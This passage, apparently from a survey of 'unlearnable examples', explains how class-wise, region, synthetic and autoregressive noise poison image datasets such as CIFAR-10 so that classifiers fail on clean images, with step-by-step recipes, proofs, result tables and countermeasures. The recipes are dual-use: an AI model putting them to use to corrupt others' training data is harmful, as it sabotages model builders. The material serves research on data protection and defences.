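Zhu and colleagues later found the same ranking for peak accuracy, but not for final accuracy. When they searched over learning rates, the highest accuracy a trainer could reach was lower with four-region noise than with error-minimizing noise in all eleven combinations of network and dataset, and 17 points lower for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At the end of training with the usual learning rate, however, error-minimizing noise gave the lower accuracy in nine of the eleven. Optimizing the noise therefore helps against a trainer who runs the full schedule, but gives no advantage over four-region noise against one who can pick the best epoch.

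A single tint per class does much less damage. Some classes share a tint, and photographs vary in overall colour and brightness, so a faint tint predicts the label poorly.

Low-frequency patterns are weaker than most of the block patterns, perhaps because they use less of the noise budget. Every value in a block pattern is at the limit of 8/255, while a smooth wave reaches the limit only at its crests. The low-frequency results also fluctuate as n grows, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to the random draw.

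Sandoval-Segura and colleagues concede that regions noise is slightly visible. The budget limits the change at each pixel, but people notice a straight-edged square shifting in one direction more easily than the same change scattered over single pixels. The four-region pattern gets part of its strength by giving up some of the invisibility that the budget is supposed to guarantee.

The patterns are quick to make. Zhu and colleagues needed about 3 seconds to poison CIFAR-10 with random class noise and about 30 seconds with four or sixteen regions, compared with 15 minutes for class-wise error-minimizing noise.

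### Learning speed

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the poisons a network learns faster have lower peaks. They measured speed by the first epoch after which training loss was below 0.5. A loss of 0.5 on an image means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 61%. They picked the threshold arbitrarily, but it suited their data, since nearly 85% of the poisons reached it by epoch 10.

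The effect probably depends on whether the network learns the pattern before it learns much from the pictures. Early in training, learning from either reduces the loss. Once the network can identify every class from the pattern, little loss remains to drive further learning from the pictures. If the pattern takes several epochs to learn, the network picks up real features of frogs and trucks in the meantime, and clean test accuracy rises.

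Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this head start when they retrained the last layer of poisoned networks on clean images. The highest accuracy from any epoch was 66.79% after training on random class noise and 48.09% after training on four-region noise, compared with about 36% for an untrained network. Yet the two poisoned networks had almost the same test accuracy at the end of training, 10.03% and 10.32%. The network trained on random noise had learned far more about the pictures in its first epochs, but later training on the noise had overwritten what it learned. Someone who wants networks to learn nothing from their photographs therefore has reason to prefer four-region noise.

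Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, found similar behaviour with an even smaller pattern. They set one pixel to the same colour in every image of a class. They chose the pixel and colour without using a network, by searching all 1,024 positions and eight extreme colours for a change that would be large and consistent across the class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached only 15.56% accuracy on clean images. The pixel can change by far more than 8/255, so this result is not comparable with those above. When training accuracy first reached 90%, the network's weights had moved much less from their starting values than they did on clean data. When Wu and colleagues continued training a network on the one-pixel data after training it on clean CIFAR-10, it also lost its ability to classify clean images.

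*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) supports the idea that networks learn shortcuts first, though on much simpler data. It examines a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits with an added colour or patch as the shortcut. The shortcut labels aligned better than the digit labels with the network's neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of which functions a network learns fastest. But the network's predictions matched the shortcut better than the digit only early in training. With random class noise on CIFAR-10, the order is reversed, and the pattern dominates the predictions late in training. A shortcut that is learned quickly therefore does not necessarily ruin the final model.

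Some of the correlation between speed and peak accuracy probably comes from failed poisons, and would appear even if speed made no difference among the successful ones. The 25 poisons include three, made by shifting colours in the images, that left final accuracy at 80% or higher. A network presumably learns such images about as slowly as clean ones and reaches a high peak because the poison barely works. All the measurements also come from ResNet-18, and different patterns may be easy for other networks to learn.

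### Why the poisoned images are linearly separable

Class patterns are linearly separable by themselves, but the poisoned images may not be, because the photographs are much stronger than the noise. Zhu and colleagues proved that the poisoned images are very likely to be linearly separable if they are large enough.

Their Theorem 4.1 covers random class noise. Take N images in C classes, each with d values between 0 and 1. For every class, draw a pattern whose d values are each +ε or −ε with equal probability. Then the poisoned dataset is linearly separable with probability at least

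1 − NC · (2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32)).

Theorem 4.2 covers patterns made of k regions, where all values in a region are equal. The bound has the same form, with k in place of d:

1 − NC · (2e^(−kε²/18) + e^(−k/32)).

The proof uses the patterns themselves as the classifier's weights. Write ⟨a, b⟩ for the sum obtained by multiplying two images value by value and adding up the results. If image x belongs to class y, its poisoned version is x + v_y, and the score for class j is

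⟨v_j, x + v_y⟩ = ⟨v_j, v_y⟩ + ⟨v_j, x⟩.

For the correct class, the first term is ⟨v_y, v_y⟩. Every entry of v_y squares to ε², so this signal is exactly dε². For a wrong class, the first term is a sum of values with random signs, which mostly cancel. The second term is interference from the photograph. It also sums values with random signs, so its typical size is at most ε√d. The signal therefore exceeds the interference if d is large enough.

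To turn this into a guarantee, Zhu and colleagues require the interference to stay below 1/3 of the signal, dε², and the overlap between different patterns to stay below 1/4 of it. The correct class then scores more than 2/3 of dε², and every wrong class scores less than 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12 of it. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result for sums of independent random values, limits the chance of breaking either condition for one image and one class. Multiplying that limit by NC covers all images and classes.

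The guarantee is empty for CIFAR-10. With d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, dε² is about 3.02 and dε²/18 is about 0.17. The first exponential term is then 2e^(−0.17), or about 1.69, and NC is 500,000. The theorem's lower bound on the probability is therefore about −845,000, which any probability satisfies. The bound would rise above zero only if d were about 253,000, the size of a colour image of roughly 290 by 290 pixels.

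The theorem does give a real guarantee for larger images with a larger budget. For the 100-class ImageNet subset, with 129,395 training images and a budget of 16/255, d needs to be about 78,000, and images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, have 150,528 values. At that size, the bound on the chance of failure is below one in a million.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the classifier from the proof on poisoned CIFAR-10, and it classified 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly. The bound is so loose partly because the proof's conditions are stricter than correct classification requires. For a plain mid-grey image, the typical interference is about 0.87, and the proof holds only if it stays below about 1.01. Roughly one random pattern in four would break that condition. The classifier can still be right then, because the correct class only has to score highest. The proof also multiplies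 the failure chance by 500,000, which loosens the bound further.

The theorem is even less informative for the four-region pattern. The pattern's blocks have separate values for red, green and blue, so the theorem's k is 12, but it would again need to be about 253,000. The argument behind the proof also fails, because each coin toss now moves 256 values together. This raises the typical interference from a mid-grey image to about 14, while the signal is still 3.02.

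A trained linear classifier can still sort these images by class. Zhu and colleagues measured 97.15% accuracy on the poisoned training set with four regions, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 100% in 2023. Training can find weights that work better than the patterns themselves. For example, a classifier could compare pixels on either side of a block's edge, where the photograph usually changes little but the tint jumps.

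The experiments do agree with the theorems that the budget matters. Zhu and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to images with 16-region noise at several strengths. The classifiers labeled 46.53% of the training images correctly with no noise, 67.85% at 1/255, 89.06% at 2/255, 98.32% at 4/255 and 99.87% at 8/255. A quarter of the usual budget is therefore enough for a linear classifier to label most of the images correctly. The same paper uses this gap between clean and poisoned data to detect poisoning.

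### What a deep network does with the pattern

The theorems show that a simple rule for classifying the poisoned images exists, but not that a deep network will find that rule or use it instead of learning from the pictures themselves.

ResNet-18 comes to depend on the patterns. Zhu and colleagues trained it on poisoned CIFAR-10, then added one class's pattern to pictures of another class. The network assigned the pattern's class to every picture with random class noise and to 99.87% of those with four-region noise. Liu and colleagues found that several kinds of unlearnable examples make deep networks behave more like linear models.

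Even so, the network does not seem to classify random noise the way the proof's classifier does. In another test, Zhu and colleagues removed the pictures and added random changes to the patterns, four times as large as the noise budget. If the changes were independent from value to value, the proof's classifier would still have identified almost every pattern, because the signal would be about fourteen times the typical interference. ResNet-18 identified only 18% to 32% of the random patterns, depending on how the changes were drawn, but 76% to 98% of the patterns with four regions. Averaging over a region cancels much of the added noise, and convolution and pooling layers already average neighbouring pixels.

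### Dependence on the network and learning rate

On CIFAR-10, random class noise reliably keeps the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way low. The two papers by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues and the one by Zhu and colleagues report three final accuracies between 10.03% and 11.64%. But two of the other networks that Zhu and colleagues tried learned a good deal from the same kind of data. In the table, all figures are in per cent, and "highest" is the best accuracy in their search over learning rates.

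| Network | Random, final | Random, highest | 4 regions, final | 4 regions, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 10.32 | 69.47 | 10.69 | 35.48 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.02 | 79.30 | 13.90 | 32.06 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 9.95 | 81.84 | 19.43 | 34.09 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.63 | 80.78 | 23.59 | 34.15 |
| Vision transformer | 55.71 | 58.10 | 21.79 | 30.13 |

DenseNet-121 reached 80.63% accuracy without any countermeasure. Its final accuracy was almost equal to its highest, so it never collapsed as ResNet-18 did. The vision transformer also kept most of its peak accuracy. For the other three networks, trying lower learning rates and stopping early can recover between 69% and 82% accuracy. With four-region noise, the same search recovers at most 35.48% on any of the five networks.

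Some simple patterns do work against DenseNet-121. Its accuracy was 23.59% with four regions, and Wu and colleagues reduced it to 11.45% with a single pixel.

Zhu and colleagues describe linear separability as sufficient, but not necessary, for making data unlearnable. Their own DenseNet-121 result contradicts the claim of sufficiency, because data with random class-wise noise is linearly separable and the network still learned from the underlying images.

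Earlier work on network architecture suggests an explanation. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues created many artificial datasets of 32 by 32 images. Each dataset had two classes that differed only in one direction, meaning a fixed pattern of pixel values such as a wave of a particular frequency, and everything else in the images was random. All the datasets were linearly separable, but DenseNet-121 did well on only a few of them, and logistic regression, a linear classifier, did better. Removing the pooling layers from the networks they tested evened out performance across directions.

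They then ranked directions by how readily a ResNet-18 separates data along them, and used the ranking to poison CIFAR-10. In each training image, they replaced the content along two neighbouring directions in the ranking with a small code for the class. Accuracy on clean images was very low when they used the top-ranked directions, but almost as high as without poisoning when they used the bottom-ranked ones. The training set was linearly separable in every case, so whether the poison worked depended on the direction of the pattern.

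Random class noise spreads its strength evenly over all directions, so only a small part falls in the directions a given network favours. A four-region pattern instead concentrates its strength in a few broad shapes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found that the favoured directions differ between architectures, which could be why the same random noise works against ResNet-18 but barely affects DenseNet-121. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the patterns in the table.

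A poisoner can make random class noise without a model, but the results also show that the noise's effect depends heavily on which model the trainer uses. This should correct a common description of such methods. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to make data unlearnable, attributes the effectiveness of poisons built without gradients, as a group, partly to their being "model-agnostic".

The training recipe matters too, and here the measurements conflict. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that random class noise left a vision transformer at 29.66%, about half of what Zhu and colleagues measured. The gap is wider on CIFAR-100, where ResNet-18 finished at 1.30% in the first paper and 53.59% in the second. Both groups started from a learning rate of 0.1, but the first trained for 60 epochs with a smoothly falling rate and the second for 200 epochs with three sudden cuts. More epochs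 should give the network more time to switch to the pattern, so the length of training is unlikely to explain the higher figure. Zhu and colleagues also trained a larger WideResNet on CIFAR-100 with the same recipe as their ResNet-18, and it finished at 2.42%.

Block patterns gave steadier results on these harder datasets. With four regions, all three networks that Zhu and colleagues tested finished below 9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and below 10% on TinyImageNet. But four regions allow only 4,096 patterns, so if 100 classes are each given one at random, there is about a 70% chance that at least two get the same one. Sixteen regions make a match practically impossible. Compared with four regions, sixteen gave a lower final accuracy but a higher peak accuracy in all six combinations of network and dataset.

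## Per-image noise drawn around a class centre

In most of the successful sample-wise noise that researchers have examined, the patterns for a class differ in detail but share a common part. Huang and colleagues saw "no explicit correlation" between sample-wise error-minimizing noise and the label, but later experiments contradict this. A poisoner can also make noise with a common part in seconds, by starting from that part and adding variation.

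### Fitting a linear classifier to the noise alone

Yu and colleagues looked for class structure in the noise alone, without the images. They generated several kinds of noise for CIFAR-10 with the original authors' code and gave each noise pattern the label of its image. They flattened each pattern into a vector, scaled it to length 1, and trained a linear classifier to predict the labels. They repeated the test with a small two-layer network.

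The table gives the percentage of the training patterns that each classifier labelled correctly. DeepConfuse trains one network to generate noise that harms another. NTGA stands for the neural tangent generalization attacks described earlier.

| Data | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9 | 70.1 |
| DeepConfuse noise | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| NTGA noise | 100.0 | 100.0 |
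| Error-minimizing noise | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Error-maximizing noise, targeted | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Error-maximizing noise, untargeted | 91.5 | 99.9 |

The classifiers were fitted to these same patterns, but 50,000 patterns are far too many for a linear classifier to memorise. With 3,072 inputs, it can usually separate points randomly assigned to two groups only if there are fewer than about 6,100 of them. The labels must therefore follow some regularity in the noise.

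The regularity probably comes partly from the model the poisoner uses. For error-minimizing noise, the poisoner adjusts every frog picture to lower the same model's loss for the same label, so the adjustments should have something in common. A targeted attack has a similar effect if it pushes all frogs towards the same wrong class. An untargeted attack can push two frogs towards different wrong classes, which may be why its noise was harder to separate.

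Yu and colleagues also tested whether the noise was linearly separable only because the source models used ReLU units, which make a network piecewise linear. When the source models used smooth tanh units instead, the linear classifier still fitted 100% of the error-minimizing and targeted noise and 92.7% of the untargeted noise.

In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the test on a wider range of noise and got almost perfect separation for every kind except autoregressive noise, where the linear classifier reached only 39.58% accuracy. They suggest that linearly separable noise is easy for optimization to find.

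A deep network might not use a linear rule for the noise even if one exists. Zhu and colleagues tested this by moving sample-wise noise from one image to an image of a different class. A ResNet-18 trained on error-minimizing noise gave 99.91% of these mixed images the label of the image the noise came from, and one trained on NTGA noise did so for 99.80%. Both networks had learned to recognise the noise independently of the image it was made for. This is hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' view that error-minimizing noise works only by making images too easy to learn from.

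Liu and colleagues found an exception in a similar test. When they shuffled robust error-minimizing noise among the training images, the network assigned the noise's label to only 17.71% of the images. Yet Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found this noise linearly separable in their test. The network may recognise the noise only when it is combined with the image the poisoner fitted it to.

### How much of the noise a class shares

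A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly even when the common part is very faint, so Zhu and colleagues measured the size of that part separately. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two patterns of the same shape and 0 for unrelated ones. They multiplied two patterns value by value, added up the results, and divided by the lengths of both patterns. They estimated the average similarity within and between classes from 10,000 randomly chosen images.

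| Sample-wise noise | Within a class | Between classes | Amplitude left in the class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTGA | 0.7757 | 0.2317 | 88% |
| Error-minimizing | 0.1232 | 0.0024 | 35% |
| Error-maximizing | 0.0253 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Autoregressive | 0.0012 | −0.0001 | 3% |

The last column follows from the first. Scale the n patterns of a class to length 1 and average them. The squared length of the average is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of patterns, including each pattern paired with itself:

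|average|² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) · c,

where c is the within-class figure. With 5,000 images per class, 1/n is only 0.0002, so the average has a length of about √c. For error-minimizing noise, √0.1232 is about 0.35. Averaging cancels nearly everything peculiar to single images and leaves a class pattern with 35% of the original amplitude.

Under a budget of 8/255, that is a typical change of at most 2.8/255 per value. With 16-region noise, a linear classifier labelled most images correctly at 2/255. If the hidden pattern is about as easy to pick out, it is strong enough for a classifier to predict the label from it alone.

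NTGA noise is much closer to class-wise noise, but its between-class similarity is also high. Part of the noise is therefore the same for every class and carries no information about the label. Its within-class similarity exceeds its between-class similarity by 0.54, so roughly half of its squared amplitude distinguishes the classes.

These figures also qualify Yu and colleagues' argument that sample-wise noise limits the damage if an original image leaks, because sample-wise methods can differ greatly in how much a single leak reveals. A trainer who recovered one noise pattern and subtracted the best-fitting multiple of it from another image of the same class would remove about 60% of the noise's squared amplitude with NTGA (0.7757²), but less than 2% with error-minimizing noise.

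A larger common part does not make a stronger poison. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-18's accuracy was 11.23% with NTGA noise, 10.09% with error-minimizing noise and 7.19% with error-maximizing noise, the reverse of their order in the table. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' 2023 paper, NTGA noise was much weaker, leaving accuracy at 40.78%.

Class averages can also miss structure. In a second comparison, Zhu and colleagues described the noise of each class by its average and by how its values vary together. They measured the distance between these descriptions with a form of KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical. For autoregressive noise, the distance was 0.0353 between classes and 0.0002 within a class, similar to the 0.0314 and 0.0004 for error-maximizing noise. Since the class averages of autoregressive noise are almost zero, its classes must differ mainly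 in how the values vary together.

### Building noise around a class centre

Yu and colleagues thought that linear separability was what made these attacks work. To test this, they created separable noise directly, without a model or any images. They adapted a procedure that Isabelle Guyon had designed for generating artificial classification problems. With the settings they used for CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

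1. Choose a patch size of 8 by 8 pixels. The pseudocode allows five patches in each direction, one more than the image needs, so a pattern starts as 25 numbers.
2. Give each class a different, randomly chosen corner of a 25-dimensional hypercube. This corner is the class centre.
3. For each image, draw 25 random numbers from a normal distribution, mix them using a random matrix that belongs to the class, and add the result to the class centre.
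4. Repeat each of the 25 numbers over a patch, join the patches, and crop the result to 32 by 32 pixels.
5. Scale the pattern to the noise budget and add it to the image.

Before scaling, the pattern for image i with label y is

P(c_y + A_y zᵢ),

where c_y is the class centre, A_y is the mixing matrix, zᵢ is the random draw for that image, and P repeats each number over its patch. Only zᵢ changes within a class. The matrix gives each class a cloud of points with its own shape, and the classes remain separable as long as the hypercube is large enough to keep the clouds apart.

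Every image therefore gets its own pattern, although the poisoner needs only one centre and one matrix per class. This makes it class-conditional noise.

Yu and colleagues limit the overall length of each pattern to √3,072 × 6/255, or about 1.30, instead of applying the usual limit of 8/255 to each value, because they want to preserve the variation within a class. The typical change is then 6/255 per value, but individual values can change by more than 8/255.

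### Strength of the synthetic noise

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise reached 13.54% accuracy on clean images, compared with 19.93% for sample-wise error-minimizing noise and 6.25% for error-maximizing noise.

The next table gives clean test accuracy in per cent for the synthetic noise on all four datasets.

| Network | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
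| VGG-11 | 18.1 | 28.3 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 8.0 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.8 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 10.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 9.7 | 10.6 | 7.6 | 14.7 |

On the two datasets with 100 classes, the synthetic noise is clearly weaker than Huang and colleagues' class-wise noise, which left ResNet-18 below 4% accuracy on both. This may be because, with so many classes, some pairs have quite similar synthetic noise. Among ten random corners of a 25-dimensional hypercube, the closest two typically differ in about seven coordinates, but among a hundred they differ in only about four.

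DenseNet-121 learned almost nothing useful from CIFAR-10 with the synthetic noise, although random class-wise noise had barely affected the network. Unlike the random noise, the synthetic noise varies from image to image within a class, so this variation does not make a poison weak. The broad patches seem to matter more for this network, as they did with four-region noise.

Yu and colleagues also tried poisoning only one, three or five classes. In each case, the network scored below 3% on clean images of the poisoned classes and above 93% on the others. Error-minimizing noise gave nearly the same results.

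Other groups found the synthetic noise weaker on CIFAR-10. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 25.75% test accuracy with the same budget, and Liu and colleagues measured 23.92% with a stated length limit of 1. Both figures are about ten points above the original result. Each group used a different training recipe, and the noise may also vary in strength between random draws.

The network still learned little that a trainer could recover. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' last-layer test, the best accuracy was 43.31%, only about seven points above that of an untrained network. Their projection method, which removes the noise from the images, worked far better and raised accuracy to 87.99%.

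### The cost of a separate pattern for every image

Yu and colleagues generated the synthetic noise for CIFAR-10 in under 3 seconds on an ordinary processor. Error-minimizing noise took about 3,500 seconds on a graphics card, and error-maximizing noise took about 4,100. On the ImageNet subset, the synthetic noise took less than 3 seconds, while the other two took more than 28,000 and 30,000 seconds.

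Optimizing sample-wise noise image by image takes a lot of compute, because each gradient step requires a forward and a backward pass through a deep network. The synthetic method replaces this optimization with one random draw and a small matrix multiplication. All three methods produce a different pattern for every image, so the number of patterns does not explain the difference in compute.

Noise drawn around a class centre is no more fragile under stronger augmentation than sample-wise error-minimizing noise, which took over a thousand times as long to make. Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on images with the class-centre noise and measured 39.5% accuracy with Mixup and 24.4% with Fast AutoAugment, compared with 57.4% and 41.6% for error-minimizing noise. Mixup still recovers a good deal of accuracy against the class-centre noise.

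### Separable noise that fails

One of Yu and colleagues' own experiments contradicts their conclusion that linear separability is sufficient for a successful attack. They left out the patches and drew a separate number for every value in the image, keeping the other settings the same. The noise should still be linearly separable, because each class's noise is again drawn around a different corner of a hypercube. Yet networks trained on the noisy images with flips and crops still had high test accuracy on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

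Yu and colleagues suggest that patches help because neighbouring pixels in natural images also resemble each other. Random crops are probably another reason. The usual crop shifts a CIFAR-10 image by up to four pixels in each direction. An 8 by 8 patch then still covers about half of its old position on average, whereas single-pixel noise lines up with its old position in only one of the 81 possible shifts. But crops cannot be the whole explanation, since random class noise also varies from pixel to pixel and still works against ResNet-18 trained with flips and crops.

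The way the noise is constructed may be another reason. The paper's anonymous draft, *What Makes Your Data Unavailable To Deep Learning?* (2022), specifies that the entries of the mixing matrix lie between −1 and 1. In D dimensions, the random part of each number then has a standard deviation of about √(D/3), which is 2.9 for 25 dimensions and 32 for 3,072. If the hypercube keeps the same side length, the class centre becomes a much smaller part of each pattern as D grows. The distance between two corners also grows with √D, so a linear classifier can separate the classes as well as before. But a deep network may learn from the pictures before it finds such a faint common part.

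Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, raise a different objection to explaining the damage by linear separability. Linear classifiers they trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images still classified more than 30% of clean images correctly, while the accuracy of deep networks fell to as little as 10%. A linear shortcut alone would not explain why the poison harms deeper networks more.

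They propose mutual information as a better measure. Here it is the amount of information that a network's internal features for a poisoned image carry about its features for the clean version. Across ten kinds of noise, the drop in mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the drop in accuracy. The ten include harmless random noise and their own method, which they designed to reduce mutual information. Without those two, the correlation falls to about 0.57, so the measure is informative but far from a complete explanation.

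Their method is also relevant to hidden class patterns. It optimizes the noise so that poisoned images of the same class have similar features inside a network and images of different classes have dissimilar ones. What the images of a class share is in these features, so their noise patterns need not look alike. ResNet-18 trained on these images reaches 9.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the lowest figure in their comparison.

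### Noise from a linear classifier

Perturbation-Induced Linearization (Liu et al., 2026) also optimizes a separate pattern for every image, but it replaces the deep source model with a linear classifier, so each gradient step takes very little computation.

The poisoner first trains the linear classifier f on the clean images and then fixes its weights. For each image x with label y, the poisoner starts from random noise δ and takes 30 gradient steps to reduce

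λ · CE(f(δ), y) + (1 − λ) · KL(f(x − δ), uniform),

with no value in δ exceeding 8/255 in size. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. It is low when the classifier can read the label from the noise alone. The KL term is low when the classifier gives every class the same probability for the altered picture. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.9, so most of the weight is on the first term.

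The poisoner subtracts the noise and publishes x − δ. Because f is linear, f(x − δ) = f(x) − f(δ), so the subtraction cancels the evidence for "frog" that the linear classifier detects in a frog picture. The pattern −δ is also a reliable sign of the label, so a network trained on these images learns to associate "frog" with the patterns that the linear classifier scores lowest for that class.

The noise is sample-wise in form, but the first term of the objective pulls it towards a class pattern. The gradient of CE(f(δ), y) depends only on the noise, the label and the fixed weights, not on the image x. With λ = 1, all images of a class should end up with nearly the same pattern, because 30 steps are enough to override the random start. Differences that depend on the image come only from the KL term.

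Liu and colleagues tested each term separately on CIFAR-10. With only the KL term, ResNet-18 reached 90.71% accuracy, so the poison had almost no effect. With only the first term, which favours one pattern per class, it reached 13.12%, compared with 15.98% for the usual mixture. The difference between the last two figures means little, because the same mixture gave 12.77% and 12.87% elsewhere in the paper. Most of the damage therefore comes from the first term. Adding the KL term did make the poison more effective against some augmentations, such as Cutout, where it lowered accuracy from 21.58% to 12.34%.

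The method also works on datasets with more classes. ResNet-18 reached 2.11% on CIFAR-100 and 2.26% on the ImageNet subset, far below the 9.0% and 11.0% that Yu and colleagues reported for their synthetic noise. On SVHN, results for five networks ranged from 9.12% to 28.48%.

Liu and colleagues needed 40.53 seconds to poison CIFAR-10, compared with 2.50 seconds for the synthetic noise, 1,650 for error-minimizing noise and 54,460 for robust error-minimizing noise. Even optimizing noise image by image can therefore be fast if the model is simple enough. Methods that need no model can still be slow. Autoregressive noise, for example, took 15,230 seconds in the same comparison.

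They also compare how well the three kinds of noise that require less computation withstand changes to the images. The table gives ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. A lower JPEG quality means stronger compression.

| Trainer's countermeasure | Error-minimizing | Synthetic | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 24.82 | 23.92 | 12.87 |
| Mixup | 48.26 | 26.41 | 11.05 |
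| Conversion to greyscale | 89.15 | 82.79 | 17.01 |
| Shuffled colour channels | 57.64 | 73.04 | 10.88 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 25.75 | 26.17 | 35.26 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 55.12 | 34.72 | 50.87 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 80.94 | 79.34 | 76.71 |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 80.21 | 79.79 | 79.25 |

Greyscale conversion defeats the first two kinds of noise, so they must rely heavily on colour. The noise from the linear classifier survives both greyscale conversion and shuffled channels, so it probably consists mostly of changes in brightness. JPEG compression weakens this noise sooner than it weakens the synthetic noise. JPEG works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and preserves the average of each block best, so noise made of flat patches of that size may survive compression better. Adversarial training removes nearly all the effect of all three, compared with the 80.59% accuracy that the same procedure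 gives on clean data.

Liu and colleagues chose the method's name because they believe such noise makes deep networks behave more like linear models. As indirect evidence, they attacked trained networks with a single gradient step, which works best when a network is close to linear. With an attack of 1/255, a network trained on half clean and half poisoned data lost 44.4 points of accuracy, compared with 28.0 for one trained on the clean half alone. But a network that relies on faint patterns might be easier to fool even if it is no more linear.

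Zhu and colleagues had tested linearity more directly in 2023, using class-wise error-minimizing noise. They blended pairs of images and compared the network's output for each blend with the same blend of its outputs for the two original images. These are equal for a linear model. The mean squared difference was 0.0002 for the poisoned network and 0.0189 for one trained on clean data.

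## One rule per class, a different pattern for every image

Noise drawn around a class centre varies from image to image, but all the noise in a class still shares a pattern. A poisoner can instead give each class a rule for computing noise, without using a shared pattern. Autoregressive methods apply the rule to random numbers, and convolution-based methods apply it to the image.

### How autoregressive noise works

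In statistics, an autoregressive process is a sequence in which each new value is a weighted sum of earlier ones:

x_t = β₁x_{t−1} + β₂x_{t−2} + … + β_p x_{t−p}.

The usual definition also adds a small random term at every step. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, leave that term out and use the process to fill an image. For one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 picture, it works as follows:

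1. Take a grid of 36 by 36 values and fill the first two rows and the first two columns with random numbers from a normal distribution.
2. Place a 3 by 3 window in the top left corner. Eight of its nine values are known. Multiply them by the eight coefficients of the class and write the sum in the ninth place, at the bottom right.
3. Move the window one pixel to the right and repeat, row by row, until the grid is full.
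4. Discard the first four rows and columns, which leaves 32 by 32 values.

The other two channels have their own coefficients. The poisoner then scales the whole pattern to a length (L2 norm) of 1 and adds it to the image. Each class needs 24 coefficients, so all of CIFAR-10 needs 240, compared with 30,720 values for class-wise noise. Every image gets a new random start and therefore a new pattern.

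A 2 by 2 window gives a simpler example. Suppose the frog rule for a new value is "left + above − upper left", and the truck rule is "half of left + half of above". In the table, the first row and the first number in each row are random starting values, and the rule determines the other four numbers.

| | Frog rule | Frog rule, new start | Truck rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 3, 0 | 0, 2, 5 | 1, 3, 0 |
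| Row 2 | 2, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 6 | 2, 2.5, 1.25 |
| Row 3 | −1, 1, −2 | 3, 5, 8 | −1, 0.75, 1 |

In every 2 by 2 window of both frog patterns, left + above − upper left − new value = 0, because this equation restates the rule. This holds even though the two patterns look unrelated. In the four windows of the truck pattern, the left side of the equation equals 1.5, −1.75, −1.25 and −1.5.

A convolutional layer computes sums of this kind by sliding a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. For a 3 by 3 rule, the matching filter consists of the eight coefficients and −1. It outputs zero everywhere on noise made with that rule, whatever the random start was.

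Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used this to build a small convolutional network by hand, without training. It applies one filter per class, replaces negative outputs with zero, and takes each filter's largest output. The score for a class is 1 minus that output. In the example above, the frog score is 1 for both frog patterns and −0.5 for the truck pattern. With ten real rules, the network classified 5,000 patterns per class without error.

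In training, the noise is added to a photograph, which makes the rule harder to detect. The coefficients of each rule add up to 1, so the weights of the matching filter add up to zero, and a uniform area such as clear sky adds nothing to the filter's output. Random crops shift the noise but preserve the rule. Horizontal flips mirror the rule, so a network would presumably need a mirrored filter too.

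### A poison that is not linearly separable

In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to autoregressive noise, and it labelled only 39.58% of the patterns correctly, compared with 53.88% for clean images. A ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise still reached only 13.77% accuracy on clean images, so a poison does not have to be linearly separable to work.

The linear fit is poor because each pattern and its negative are equally likely. Flipping the sign of the random start flips the sign of every later value, and the negated pattern still follows the same rule. Class averages are therefore close to zero, as Zhu, Yu and Gao had measured. A linear classifier's weighted sum changes sign when the pattern does, while a filter that outputs zero for a pattern also outputs zero for its negative.

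This puts a ceiling on any linear classifier. It can label both a pattern and its negative correctly only if the class has a larger added constant than every other class, which at most one class can have. For the other nine classes, it can get at most one of each pair right. Its average accuracy on new patterns is therefore at most (100 + 9 × 50) / 10 = 55%, however well the poisoner's rules differ. (The argument ignores the slight clipping when a noisy pixel would become darker than black or brighter than white.)

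The same obstacle appears when the noise is on the images. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) reports that linear models fit images with autoregressive noise about as well as they fit clean images, so a trainer cannot use linear separability to detect the poison. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' projection method does not help either, since it leaves accuracy at 13.03%.

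They suggest describing effective noise as "simple" instead of linearly separable. This fits the evidence but is harder to test, because what counts as simple depends on the network. Autoregressive noise is designed to be simple for a convolutional network. In the 2022 experiments, it also limited a vision transformer to 19.66% accuracy. This surprised the researchers, because a transformer does not rely on sliding small filters over the image.

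### Strength compared with class-wise noise

The 2022 experiments compare autoregressive noise with three kinds of random class-wise noise and two kinds of optimized sample-wise noise. All the noise has the same overall length. The table gives ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

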